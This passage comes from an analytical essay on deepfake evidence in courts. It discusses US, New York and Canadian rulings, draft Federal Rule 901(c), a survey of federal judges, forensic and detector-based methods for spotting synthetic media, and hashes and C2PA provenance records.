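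The missing device also made things difficult for Amyda, because a forensic examiner might have found any signs of fabrication on it. Without it, the defence had little to examine except the picture. The Iowa Court of Appeals, which had earlier upheld the conviction, remarked that nothing about the video gave "even the slightest hint" of artificial creation. As fakes improve, the lack of such hints will be weaker evidence that a video is genuine. The court also treated the deepfake question as one of weight, and Amyda did argue to the jury, without support, that the video was fake.

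### New York's stricter answer

New York's highest court had reached the opposite result in February 2026 in *Matter of M.S.*, the family-court case mentioned earlier. The videos purported to show an adult sexually abusing a child, and the court held by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated them. The majority noted that a party who had held the videos was technically skilled. It also reasoned that a match between the rooms on screen and the real home was not enough, because most fabricated videos "leverage" real details from real recordings.

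Judge Singas objected in dissent that the majority had no evidence of fabrication, only "sheer surmise" that someone with technical skills might have made a deepfake. On this reading of the majority's decision, anyone who says "deepfake" can force the other side to hire a video-authentication expert. Judge Troutman asked how a party could disprove such an accusation if circumstantial evidence was not allowed. Singas cited courts elsewhere that had refused to require that much proof, including Maryland's highest court, which held in *Mooney v. State* (2024) that the party offering evidence need not rule out every possibility inconsistent with authenticity.

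The majority was right about how forgers work, and its point about matching details is especially strong when the suspected forger had access to the home. But that point is a reason to give matching details less weight, and in *M.S.* the party offering the videos lost even though the opponent had no evidence that anyone had faked them. A rule like that would have kept the jury from seeing the video in *Amyda*.

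### Canada

Mach's *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (2026) reports that Canadian courts have mostly faced claims of fakery in criminal cases, where lawyers call them the "deepfake defence". In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario man stood trial for impersonating a police officer, obstructing an officer and assaulting an officer causing bodily harm. CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026) explains that the charges arose during a traffic stop of another motorist, and that the officer's body camera and the police car's camera both recorded the whole encounter. The judge, Brock Jones, accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the man's unsupported claims that someone had manipulated the footage. Such a claim is much less plausible when there are two cameras, because a forger would have to produce two fakes that matched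 from different angles.

In *R. v. Cheng*, another Ontario decision from 2025, the court took the possibility of manipulation somewhat more seriously. It agreed that because people can alter electronic records, it had to consider carefully how much weight to give the exhibits. This is compatible with *Medow*, because a judge can refuse to exclude a recording based on speculation and still consider how well other evidence supports it.

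The Canadian Judicial Council, the body of senior judges that oversees the country's federally appointed judges, cites both decisions in guidance published in October 2026. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), a defence lawyer's summary, explains that the guidance is not binding and creates no new law. Under the guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. A challenger needs evidence, such as unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history, a missing original or someone's motive to fabricate. A Canadian judge could therefore have treated the lost device in *Amyda* as a reason for closer scrutiny, though probably not for exclusion.

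The guidance also distinguishes between disputes over whether a file was altered and disputes over whether the events it shows happened. Storage logs can establish that nobody changed a video after saving it, but not whether it was already a deepfake when it was saved. Judges should also listen for witnesses who say only "I received this video from another person", because they can say where a copy came from but not whether the events in it happened.

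That distinction exposes a weakness in the Canada Evidence Act. Kelly Friedman, a litigator whom Mach interviewed, objects that the Act presumes electronic evidence to be authentic if the system that stored it was working properly, a test many deepfakes would pass. Strictly, the presumption covers only the integrity of the storage system, and the Act separately requires the party offering the evidence to authenticate it. But the authentication threshold is low, so Friedman's practical complaint is fair. The presumption resembles the English one about working computers, and neither helps much when someone has used a working computer to store false evidence.

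### The text of draft Rule 901(c)

The American rules committee has tried to write the two-sided approach into a rule. The working text in Furman's report has five parts.

| Part | What it provides |
|---|---|
| (1) Opponent's showing | An opponent who says that generative AI fabricated an item, "in whole or in part", must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" before the judge has to inquire |
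| (2) Proponent's showing | If the opponent does so, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is "more likely than not authentic" |
| (3) Scope | The rule covers Rule 901 and also Rule 902, under which some items, such as newspapers, normally need no witness |
| (4) Notice | The opponent must give reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge orders otherwise |
| (5) Definition | Generative AI is a system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content |

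The opponent has to meet only the lower of the two standards in Rule 104, and the proponent must then meet the higher one. Furman calls the higher standard the key innovation, because it would require judges to be stricter gatekeepers.

The committee limited the draft to generative AI partly because of a report by Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, who feared that a broader term would cover ordinary tools such as sharpening filters for security video. The narrower term may still cover some of these tools, because many upscalers generate new detail and a sharpened clip could count as fabricated "in part". The limit also means that the draft does not cover fakes made with ordinary editing software. Furman asked in May whether the rule should cover every kind of fake, which would avoid the need for a definition. Capra had reservations, because this would change settled law on matters such as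 social-media posts.

### One doorbell video, two challenges

Suppose a homeowner sues a neighbour for smashing a car window. The homeowner was away that night but has a doorbell video that appears to show the neighbour doing it at 9.14 pm.

The neighbour's lawyer first argues only that anyone can make such a video now. Under the draft, this argument fails at step one because it applies equally to every video. The homeowner still has to authenticate the video under the ordinary standard, and can do so by explaining how the camera works and identifying the driveway and the neighbour. The judge then admits the video.

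A sworn denial from the neighbour would be harder to deal with. Furman worried that a defendant could shift the burden to the government just by swearing, "That is not me." Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. "That is not me" does not point to fabrication, because it is consistent with a genuine video of someone who looks similar. "I was in another city, and here is my hotel bill" is stronger, but it also leaves open that the camera filmed someone else.

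In the second challenge, the neighbour has examined the file. The clock in the picture shows 9.14 pm on Friday, but the file's data gives its creation date as Sunday. The homeowner has only a copy, and the original is no longer on the doorbell company's server. Both facts may have innocent explanations, since copying a file can change its date and many companies delete clips after a month. Originals also go missing by accident. In *State v. Manning*, an Iowa assault case, police had only an officer's body-camera recording of a shop's surveillance video. According to FindLaw, prosecutors said the shop had supplied the wrong time stamps and the detective noticed too late to get the right footage.

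Invented numbers can show how much these two facts might prove. Suppose one in ten disputed doorbell videos is fake, and mismatched dates appear in half of the fakes but only a tenth of the genuine videos. A mismatch then raises the chance that a video is fake from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent. If the original is missing for 60 per cent of fakes and 30 per cent of genuine videos, its absence raises the chance further, to about 53 per cent. This calculation treats the two facts as independent. Often they are not, because sending someone a copy can both change the date and leave the sender without the original, so the true figure should be lower. But the judge only has to decide whether a reasonable person could find fabrication, and would probably decide that one could.

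The wording is still a problem, because a wrong date or a lost original doesn't point specifically to generative AI. Someone might have edited a real clip by hand. A strict judge could hold that the neighbour has shown tampering, but not the kind the draft covers, and so apply the lower standard. That would make little sense, which is a good argument for Furman's suggestion to cover all fakes.

If the neighbour passes step one, the homeowner must persuade the judge that the video is probably genuine, starting from a chance of about 47 per cent. Testimony from a friend who recognises the neighbour's face adds almost no evidence that the video is genuine, since a competent fake would show the same face. The committee's draft note therefore says that testimony from a witness with knowledge will not "ordinarily" be enough at this step. That is too broad if it also covers a passer-by who saw the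 neighbour smash the window, because that testimony would usually support the video strongly.

The doorbell company's records could be stronger evidence than a friend's recognition. Suppose its log shows that the camera uploaded a clip of the same length at 9.14 pm. If such an entry would exist for 90 per cent of genuine videos and only 5 per cent of fakes, the chance that the video is genuine rises from 47 to about 94 per cent. The homeowner could get the log by subpoena, perhaps without an expert.

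Under existing law, the friend's recognition would usually be enough. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a dispute over a settlement, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake. A federal court in Virginia held an evidentiary hearing and accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Capra told the committee that the draft would change the results in both *Burnley* and *M.S.* That is plausible for *M.S.*, where the majority had no evidence of fabrication. In *Burnley*, the result would depend on whether the defendant offered more than a denial.

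### Rival designs

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, who works on law and machine learning, proposed a different second step. In one version of their rule, once the opponent shows that a jury could reasonably find that AI fabricated or altered an item, the proponent must show that its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* reports that Capra did not like their proposal. An earlier version required the opponent to prove that the item was probably fake, but an item that is probably fake has little value for the judge to weigh. The later version avoids that difficulty but gives little guidance in the cases that matter most, where an item would be extremely valuable if genuine and extremely damaging if fake, such as when the doorbell video is the only evidence against the neighbour.

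Delfino proposes that judges, instead of juries, decide whether evidence is authentic. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Delfino argues that jurors can't reliably detect deepfakes and complains that the committee dismissed the proposal "out of hand". But judges may be no better at detecting them. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) introduces a paper that casts doubt on whether anyone the rules rely on can tell real from synthetic media. Judges still have advantages that don't depend on their ability to spot fakes, such as time before trial, the power to order parties to produce files, and experience of earlier disputes.

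Taking the question away from the jury altogether would also be difficult in criminal cases. In *Crane v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a defendant could tell the jury about the circumstances of a confession even after the judge had ruled it voluntary. A defendant would have a similar argument for telling jurors why a video is fake. Draft Rule 901(c) avoids this problem because the opponent can still contest the video in front of the jury.

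In a trial without a jury, the judge who excludes a fake recording has already watched it. A speaker quoted in Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* argued that someone other than the trial judge should therefore decide whether a recording is a deepfake. This would help most in family courts, but many of them may not have a second judge available.

Edward Cheng, an evidence scholar, thinks the existing rules are enough. He argues that if fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely on the person who vouches for them. Capra replied that many jurors would be fooled before they had fully adjusted, and that a general distrust of video wouldn't help them tell fake videos from real ones. *Amyda* is a further problem for Cheng's argument, because the victim was asleep and nobody could vouch for what happened. Jurors who trusted only witnesses would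 have had to disregard a genuine recording of the crime.

| Design | Admitting a fake | Excluding a true recording | A party who cannot pay an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules, as in *Amyda* | Likely if the fake is good, because recognition is enough | Unlikely | Can easily get a true recording admitted, but has trouble keeping a fake out |
| New York majority in *M.S.* | Less likely | Likely, even with no evidence of fakery | May lose a true recording to a bare accusation |
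| Draft Rule 901(c) | Less likely, if the opponent can pass step one | Possible once the opponent passes step one | May need help at either step |
| Grimm and Grossman | Depends on how the judge balances value and harm | Depends on the same balance | Faces a similar cost with a less predictable result |
| Delfino | Depends on the judge's ability to detect it | Possible whenever the judge wrongly doubts it | Must persuade the judge, perhaps against a paid expert |

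The draft's main weakness in catching fakes is the first showing it requires from the opponent. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how an opponent could ever make that showing if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that the opponent could look beyond the picture, for example at which device the file came from and what other files surround it. This only helps an opponent who can get access to the device. A poor defendant who knows a video is false, but whose accuser holds the phone, may have nothing to offer except a denial.

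The higher standard at step two can also exclude genuine evidence. Suppose a defendant offers a phone video as an alibi, prosecutors produce evidence that it was fabricated, and the judge puts the chance that the video is genuine at 45 per cent. Under the draft, the judge must exclude the video, although a 45 per cent chance that the alibi is real could easily give a juror reasonable doubt. One committee member objected that the draft would treat prosecution and defence unequally. Its wording is the same for both sides, but this example suggests that its effect would be harsher on the defence.

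On balance, draft Rule 901(c) handles the two errors better than the competing proposals, because the proponent faces a higher burden only when there is some reason to suspect the particular item. It would work better if judges let an opponent who has a specific but unproved suspicion inspect the original file or device before deciding whether step one is met. Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert and, in most civil cases, decide how the parties share the fee. Grossman is helping to build a cheaper alternative, which, according to Canadian Lawyer, is meant to be a free, open-source framework that family judges and people without lawyers can use to check whether someone has manipulated a recording or document.

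### What federal judges reported

The committee wanted to know whether the problem was common enough to justify a rule, so it asked the Federal Judicial Center to survey judges. Between 15 and 30 January 2026, researchers invited all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, plus those of two specialised courts, and 931 (45 per cent) responded. Of the 929 who answered the main question, 15 (about 1.6 per cent) said that a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake. In 2024 and 2025, ten of the 15 had seen one such challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

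The survey counted challenges, so its total includes both correct and false accusations and misses every fake that nobody challenged. It may also include disputes that were not about deepfakes. The researchers traced four of the cases, and one concerned a zoomed-in clip of a video already in evidence. In another, *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik*, the expert report challenging a video came too late, so the judge's order offers little guidance on how to decide such a dispute. The most serious of the four was the Texas informant's case.

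| Question | Judges who had met a challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Did you, or would you, require a first showing from the challenger? | 8 of 17 yes (47%) | 745 of 905 yes (82%) |
| Should the authentication rules change to address deepfakes? | 5 of 15 yes (33%) | 487 of 889 yes (55%) |

The 17 judges in the first row include two who had skipped the opening question. The second row is weak evidence that experience makes judges less interested in a new rule. It rests on only 15 answers, so the true figure among experienced judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent, and the two groups may not differ at all.

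The 82 per cent figure is weaker support for the first step of the draft than it looks, because many of those judges would ask for less than that step requires. Of the 679 who described the showing they had in mind, 42 per cent wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35 per cent would have accepted an argument giving reasons for suspicion. Only 3 per cent mentioned expert evidence, which is reassuring for litigants who can't afford it. Another 4 per cent would have first asked the proponent for more information.

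The committee took the small number of challenges as a reason to wait. In October, OpenAI and Meta warned it that deepfakes could make recordings harder for US courts to authenticate, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The number of challenges is weak evidence of whether a rule is needed, because a rule would also affect recordings that nobody currently thinks to question. The better evidence for a rule is that judges who had faced a challenge split almost evenly over whether the challenger had to show anything first. Until the committee acts, one federal judge may require a litigant who calls a recording a deepfake to produce evidence, while another begins an inquiry as soon as the claim is made.

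## Detecting synthetic media by forensic examination

A litigant who must show that a recording may be fake will often need a forensic examiner. The examiner compares the file with what the claimed camera and history would have produced. It makes sense to examine the file itself first, then the picture and sound, and to run a trained detector last, because a detector's score is hard to interpret without the other evidence.

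### Traces in the file

A video file consists of labelled blocks that hold the pictures, the sound, the timing and details of the device. A phone's software writes these blocks in a characteristic order, and editing programs often use a different one. An examiner can record a test clip on the same model of phone, running the same software version, and compare the two files. A mismatch suggests that another program saved the file after the camera did, but doesn't show what that program changed. WhatsApp and similar apps usually compress videos again and remove most of the metadata, so a genuine clip that a witness forwarded can look as irregular as an edited one. A match is not conclusive either, because free software can rewrite a date, and a phone that films a fake playing on a screen produces a regular file.

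Compression also leaves traces. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Suppose one program saves a picture with a step of 10, and another saves it again with a step of 7. Strengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 become 7, 21, 28, 42 and 49. Almost none become 14 or 35, and an examiner who finds those gaps can infer the earlier save. If one part of the picture lacks the gaps, someone may have pasted that part in.

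Video has a similar weakness. If someone cuts frames from a compressed video and saves it again, the new groups of frames no longer line up with the old ones, and the stored corrections to predicted frames may jump in size at regular intervals. But saving a file twice is common, and a social-media site can erase the earlier traces by saving the video again at lower quality.

Sensor noise can link a picture to a particular camera. Some pixels on a sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others, and the pattern stays much the same from picture to picture. To measure it, the examiner takes perhaps 50 pictures of a plain surface with the camera, subtracts a smoothed copy of each and averages what remains, which cuts the random noise about sevenfold and leaves the fixed pattern. The examiner then checks how closely the noise in the disputed picture matches that pattern.

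Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009) tested this method on more than a million photographs from 6,896 cameras. At a setting that gave about 24 false matches per million comparisons, it missed about 2.4 per cent of true matches. Those figures may be too favourable for modern phones, because Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2021) found that some newer models produced many more false matches. A laboratory therefore has to test the model in question. Cropping, resizing, image stabilisation and heavy compression can also hide the pattern, so its absence does not prove that AI made the picture. To make the comparison, the examiner needs the camera or other pictures known to come from it.

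### Traces in the picture and sound

Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, has developed several tests of whether the geometry of an image is consistent. If a single lamp lights a scene, a straight line from any point on a shadow through the corner or edge that cast it will lead back to the lamp. In a photograph, all such lines should meet at one point, which may lie outside the frame. Parallel edges, such as the two sides of a straight road, should also converge consistently.

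Forwarding a file affects these tests much less than it affects file traces, because compression blurs a shadow but does not move it. But the tests need clear shadows or straight edges, and a second light source can make their results misleading. They are also poor at catching face swaps, because the forger starts with a real video in which the background and most of the shadows are correct.

In a video of someone talking, the examiner can check whether the lips close for the sounds of *m*, *b* and *p*. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that looks for videos in which the mouth stays open during these sounds. At 30 frames a second, a closure lasting a tenth of a second should appear in about three frames, but if a messaging app lowers the rate to 10 frames a second, it may appear in only one. An app can also delay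 the whole soundtrack slightly. A constant delay is usually innocent, but a mouth that matches most words and misses a few is more suspicious. The test doesn't work on audio alone, such as a cloned voice on a telephone call.

### How a trained detector works

Developers train a detector on two labelled collections, one of genuine files and one of fakes. A neural network gives each file a score between 0 and 1, and a training program adjusts the network so that fakes score higher. The developers then choose a threshold above which the software reports a fake. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more fakes.

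The network can exploit any difference between the genuine and fake pictures, even one unrelated to fakery. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used dataset in which the genuine pictures were JPEGs and the fakes were in another format. A detector could do well partly by recognising JPEG compression. When the researchers removed this difference and a similar one in picture size, accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points.

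Detectors also tend to learn the traces left by particular generators. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found that detectors trained on pictures from one older family of image generators recognised that family's traces but labelled nearly everything else as real, including pictures from the newer diffusion models. A developer can fix this by adding diffusion pictures to the training data, but the problem may return with the next kind of generator. A forger can also run a fake through a public detector repeatedly, making small changes until it passes.

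### From the laboratory to real recordings

Detectors do best when the test resembles their training. For *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler and colleagues altered 1,000 online videos with four methods of face manipulation, then trained and tested detectors on separate parts of the collection. The best detector was correct about 99 per cent of the time on uncompressed video and 81 per cent on heavily compressed video. Both tests used fakes made with the same four methods, so compression alone caused the drop.

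Detectors are even less accurate on unfamiliar material. In a competition that Facebook ran in 2020, the best entry on the public test videos scored about 83 per cent. The winner scored only 65 per cent on a hidden set that included videos from other sources, where guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses material closer to what a court might see. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, taken from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Many of the files came from people who had asked a public checking service whether they were real. The paper measures performance by the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine file. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a 50 per cent drop would reduce a perfect detector to guessing. The leading open-source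 detectors scored 50 per cent lower for video than on earlier benchmarks, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images.

Commercial detectors did better. The best were right about 78 per cent of the time on video, 82 per cent on images and 89 per cent on audio. Open-source detectors also improved after being retrained on part of the new collection. But somebody must first gather and label enough fakes from the new generators, so a fake made with a recent tool is likely to be the hardest to catch.

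The high figure for audio calls for some caution. Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, tested detectors on 37.9 hours of genuine and fake recordings of politicians and other public figures. Some detectors made around ten times as many errors as they had on the standard laboratory benchmark. In 2025, researchers at CSIRO (Australia's national science agency) and a Korean university assessed 16 leading detectors and found none that could reliably identify real-world deepfakes.

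All these tests predate the image, video and voice generators of late 2026, and companies have updated their detectors since the tests were run. An expert who testifies today can't rely on a 2024 figure alone and needs a test that includes recent generators and the compression applied to the exhibit.

### What a flag means

Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time on both fake and genuine exhibits, and a court runs it on 10,000 exhibits, 100 of which are fake. The detector correctly flags 90 of the fakes but also flags 990 of the 9,900 genuine exhibits. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged exhibits are fake, so a flagged exhibit has about an 8 per cent chance of being fake. A lawyer who tells the jury that the chance is 90 per cent has confused how often the detector flags fakes with how often flagged exhibits are fake.

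Courts do not screen every exhibit, though, and a recording that someone has seriously challenged is more likely to be fake than one picked at random. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the detector's result separately from everything else known about the case. It is the chance of the result if the file is fake, divided by the chance of the same result if the file is genuine. For this detector it is 90 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 9. Multiplying the odds before the test by 9 gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, a probability of 8 per cent, as before.

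The table also shows that a detector that is right 78 per cent of the time on both kinds of file has a likelihood ratio of only about 3.5. The best commercial video detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* had about the same accuracy.

| Chance of fakery before the test | After a flag, 90% detector | After a flag, 78% detector | After no flag, 90% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 28% | 1% |
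| 50% | 90% | 78% | 10% |

Other evidence in the case affects how likely fabrication seems at the outset. According to Brinsa, Capra proposed in a September 2026 memo that the note to draft Rule 901(c) list eight kinds of fact that could support a claim of fabrication. Besides problems with the file like those in the doorbell example, they include evidence that contradicts the item independently and the fact that the party offering it is known to have used generative AI. Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording.

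Suppose the party offering a video has used face-swapping software and cannot produce the phone, and that these facts together are 20 times as likely if the video is fake. They raise the chance of fakery from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, and a flag from the 90 per cent detector then raises it to about 65 per cent. If instead a second camera filmed the same event, and matching footage is 50 times as likely when the first video is genuine, the chance after a flag is only about 0.2 per cent. The detector flags the first video in both cases, but it would be a mistake to treat that video as suspect when the matching footage exists.

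As with the doorbell video, multiplying the ratios works only if the evidence is independent. Two detectors trained on the same collections tend to make the same mistakes, so two flags do not give a combined ratio of 81. If a litigant runs a genuine video through ten independent detectors, each with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will flag it. The litigant could then report only the flags, so the other side should ask for every result.

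To interpret a detector score of 0.97, an expert has to know how often comparable fake and genuine files get similar scores. If 12 per cent of fakes and 2 per cent of genuine files score around 0.97, the likelihood ratio is 6, which means that such a score is six times as likely if the file is fake. A score of 0.97 does not mean that there is a 97 per cent chance that the file is fake. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' 2015 guidance recommends that experts report likelihood ratios. This seems right, because the expert can measure the detector's errors, while the judge or jury weighs the rest of the case.

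### *Daubert*, *Frye* and detector scores

There appears to be no leading US ruling on whether a trained deepfake detector meets either test for expert methods. This is unsurprising, since few federal judges have faced a deepfake challenge. The closest precedents concern older techniques. In *United States v. Railey*, a federal case in Alabama in the early 2010s, sensor-noise evidence survived a *Daubert* challenge. Specialists had published a physical explanation of that method, and researchers had measured its error rate on a very large number of cameras.

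A detector's proponent could quite easily satisfy the *Daubert* factors of testing and peer review, because researchers have tested many detectors and journals and conferences have reviewed the work. The error rate is harder to establish because it can change greatly with the generator, the compression and the software version. As with an AI upscaler, the expert would need tests on files resembling the exhibit, and the vendor's advertised accuracy would not be enough.

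*Frye* looks harder to satisfy at present. IBA says no reliable technology yet exists for identifying deepfakes, and Maura Grossman told a panel reported by Thomson Reuters that courts should not trust AI tools without substantial scientific work. These two remarks are not a survey of the field, but a proponent would have to show general acceptance despite such doubts. As in *Puloka*, much would depend on whether the judge looked for that acceptance among forensic examiners or among the engineers who build detectors.

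The history of the polygraph suggests that judges will be wary of deepfake detectors. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, noting that scientists disagreed about its reliability. Some justices also worried that jurors would give it too much weight. A deepfake score raises a similar worry, since it seems to answer the question the jury has to decide. The comparison is imperfect because an examiner can test a detector on files of known origin, while it is often hard to know whether a person in a real investigation was lying.

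A detector could be useful before trial even if the jury never hears about it. The rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply when a judge decides a preliminary fact under Rule 104(a). So a judge deciding whether an item is probably genuine, at the second step of draft Rule 901(c), could probably consider a score that would be inadmissible at trial. The likelihood ratio would still matter, because a judge who did not ask for it could easily give a flag too much weight.

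### The October 2026 panel

On 15 October 2026, the federal rules committee heard from people who make or study synthetic media. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting them would exist in the future. She also said that companies use separate watermarking systems, which provide no universal way to check a file. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material, and that producing such output now takes little time or money.

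Anderson's claim is much stronger than Norder's, because people may be unable to see a difference that software can measure. Norder's work has included assessing how far detection degrades when someone tries to defeat it. Brinsa considers the two companies' warnings candid but treats them as a prediction, which is fair. However, both speakers have worked on labelling systems, which look more valuable if detection is hopeless.

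Anderson's pessimism about pixels has some mathematical support. If generated pictures had exactly the same statistics as camera pictures, no detector using only the picture could do better than guessing. If the two distributions overlapped by 90 per cent, the best possible detector would be right 55 per cent of the time on equal numbers of each. Nobody has shown that generators have reached this point. Even if they do, an examiner could still look for the camera's noise pattern, inspect the phone, or establish that the person shown was somewhere else.

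The panel also included Farid, James Horan of NIST and the Northwestern computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian, as well as a digital-forensics expert witness and a litigation-support specialist from the federal defender system. Press coverage focused on the companies, so it is hard to tell how far the others disagreed with Anderson. The academics' earlier work suggests more faith in examination, using approaches that don't require one program to be right about every file. Farid looks for physical inconsistencies that a person can check and explain in court. According to Northwestern Buffett, Subrahmanian had previously presented detection research to judges, including findings from the Global Online Deepfake Detection System, which combines many detectors with human analysts' judgement.

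### An acquittal in New Hampshire

In New Hampshire's first prosecution under a new deepfake law, the state had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a video was a deepfake, whereas most disputes about deepfakes concern whether an exhibit is genuine. The defendant was Jaxen Cole, a motorcycle stunt rider with a large online following. Prosecutors alleged that in February 2025 Cole posted police body-camera video in which someone had digitally changed what Officer John Skehan said. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that in the posted version the officer tells Cole, "you are obviously the best at what you do".

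In September 2026, a jury found Cole not guilty on both felony counts (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) presents the verdict as an example of how hard it is to prove that AI generated something.

The case is weak evidence for that conclusion. The Laconia Daily Sun describes the law as defining a deepfake as media in which someone has digitally altered a person's face, body or voice so that, for example, the person appears to say something they never said. Prosecutors therefore had to prove the alteration but did not strictly have to prove that AI was used. The police also had the original footage. If the compliments were missing from it, playing the two versions side by side would have been far more persuasive than any detector's score.

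Under New Hampshire law, the state also had to prove that Cole acted knowingly and meant to embarrass, harass, defame or otherwise harm the person shown. Before trial, Cole's lawyer said that the video was satire or parody, which the state and federal constitutions protect. The jury returned a general verdict of not guilty, which does not include reasons. Jurors may have accepted the lawyer's argument, or doubted that a video of an officer praising a stunt rider was meant to harm the officer.

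Forensic proof could matter much more under another part of the same law, which creates a separate felony when a deepfake leads to the arrest of the person it depicts and makes the offender liable for that person's legal costs. If the forger invented the whole event, police would have no original recording to compare with the fake, so prosecutors would have to rely on a forensic examiner, the forger's devices and evidence of where the person depicted really was.

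## Provenance records, watermarks and chain of custody

A forensic examiner must work out the history of a finished file, called its provenance. It is often easier to record that history as it happens and check the record later. Police compute a hash of the files they seize, some cameras digitally sign the pictures they take, and several AI companies hide a watermark in the pictures their models generate.

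### Hashes and the chain of custody

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different one. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so in practice nobody can make a second file to match a given hash.

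Suppose detectives seize a phone on 3 March that contains a video of a stabbing. A technician copies the video, computes its hash and writes the hash on the property form, next to the names of everyone who handles the phone. In November an examiner computes the hash of the trial exhibit. If the two hashes match, the exhibit is identical to the file the technician copied, even if the chain of custody has a gap in July. But the hashes would also match if the phone's owner had made the video with AI on 1 March, because comparing them can't show what happened before 3 March.

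The recorded hash also needs protection, because an officer who controls both the video and the form could alter the video and change the hash on the form to match. Sending the hash to the defence on the day of the seizure prevents this. If the hashes differ, the examiner still has to find out why, since correcting a date in the file changes the hash as much as adding a knife to the picture. Researchers can also build two different files that share a hash under the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a forger could prepare a harmless version and an incriminating one together and swap them later.

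Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) has allowed American federal courts to accept a written certificate in place of a witness to authenticate data copied from a device or file. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a technician who copies a suspect's phone in San Diego and a colleague who examines the copy in Atlanta. Previously both had to testify. Now the first can certify that the hashes matched, and only the second has to come to court, provided the other side has had notice and does not dispute the copying. According to the rulemakers' note, quoted in Law Journal Newsletters (2018), matching hashes make it "highly improbable that the original and copy are not identical".

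Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. In another example from the 2016 article, a driver is accused of a hit-and-run at 2.15 pm. His iPhone has two photographs of his home, with GPS coordinates and a time of about 1 pm. A technician can certify how the phone records times and places. The certificate saves the cost of a witness, but the alibi is still weak because the driver had over an hour to travel a few miles.

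The opponent can still raise every other objection, including hearsay. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), Facebook's records could confirm that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. Prosecutors still had to prove that the defendant was the person using the "Billy Button" account, which they did partly through his admission that the account was his. A certificate also can't show that a file isn't a deepfake, because a technician can truthfully certify a perfect copy of a fake.

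Section 63 of India's Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, which replaced the colonial-era evidence act in July 2024, requires a party who offers a copy of an electronic record to file a two-part certificate. The party completes one part and an expert the other, and both state the file's hash and the function that produced it. In the United States, a party can call a witness instead of filing a certificate. The Indian form lists MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256, and a careful lawyer should use SHA-256, the most secure of the three. The party also certifies that the device was working properly, which leaves the same gap as England's presumption that computers work correctly.

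### One photograph with Content Credentials

Police can hash a file only once they have it. To cover the time before that, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has designed a record that starts in the camera. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out how cameras and editing programs should write the record and how other software should check it.

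Suppose someone photographs a bulldozer on the wrong side of a property line, and the landowner later sues. The camera records several statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the time and perhaps the location. One statement contains a hash of the image, which ties the record to this picture. The camera then lists the hashes of all the statements and signs the list with a private key, a secret number stored inside the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the recorded time, that statement no longer matches its hash in the list, and if they also change the hash to match, the signature check fails.

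A valid signature shows only that someone had the key, so the landowner's expert also has to know whose key it was. A digital certificate links the key to a particular manufacturer or device, and is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities. C2PA (2025) describes a public list of authorities that meet its requirements, and another of organisations that issue trusted time stamps. A time stamp proves that the signed picture existed by a certain moment, and is better evidence than the camera's own clock, which the owner can set to any date.

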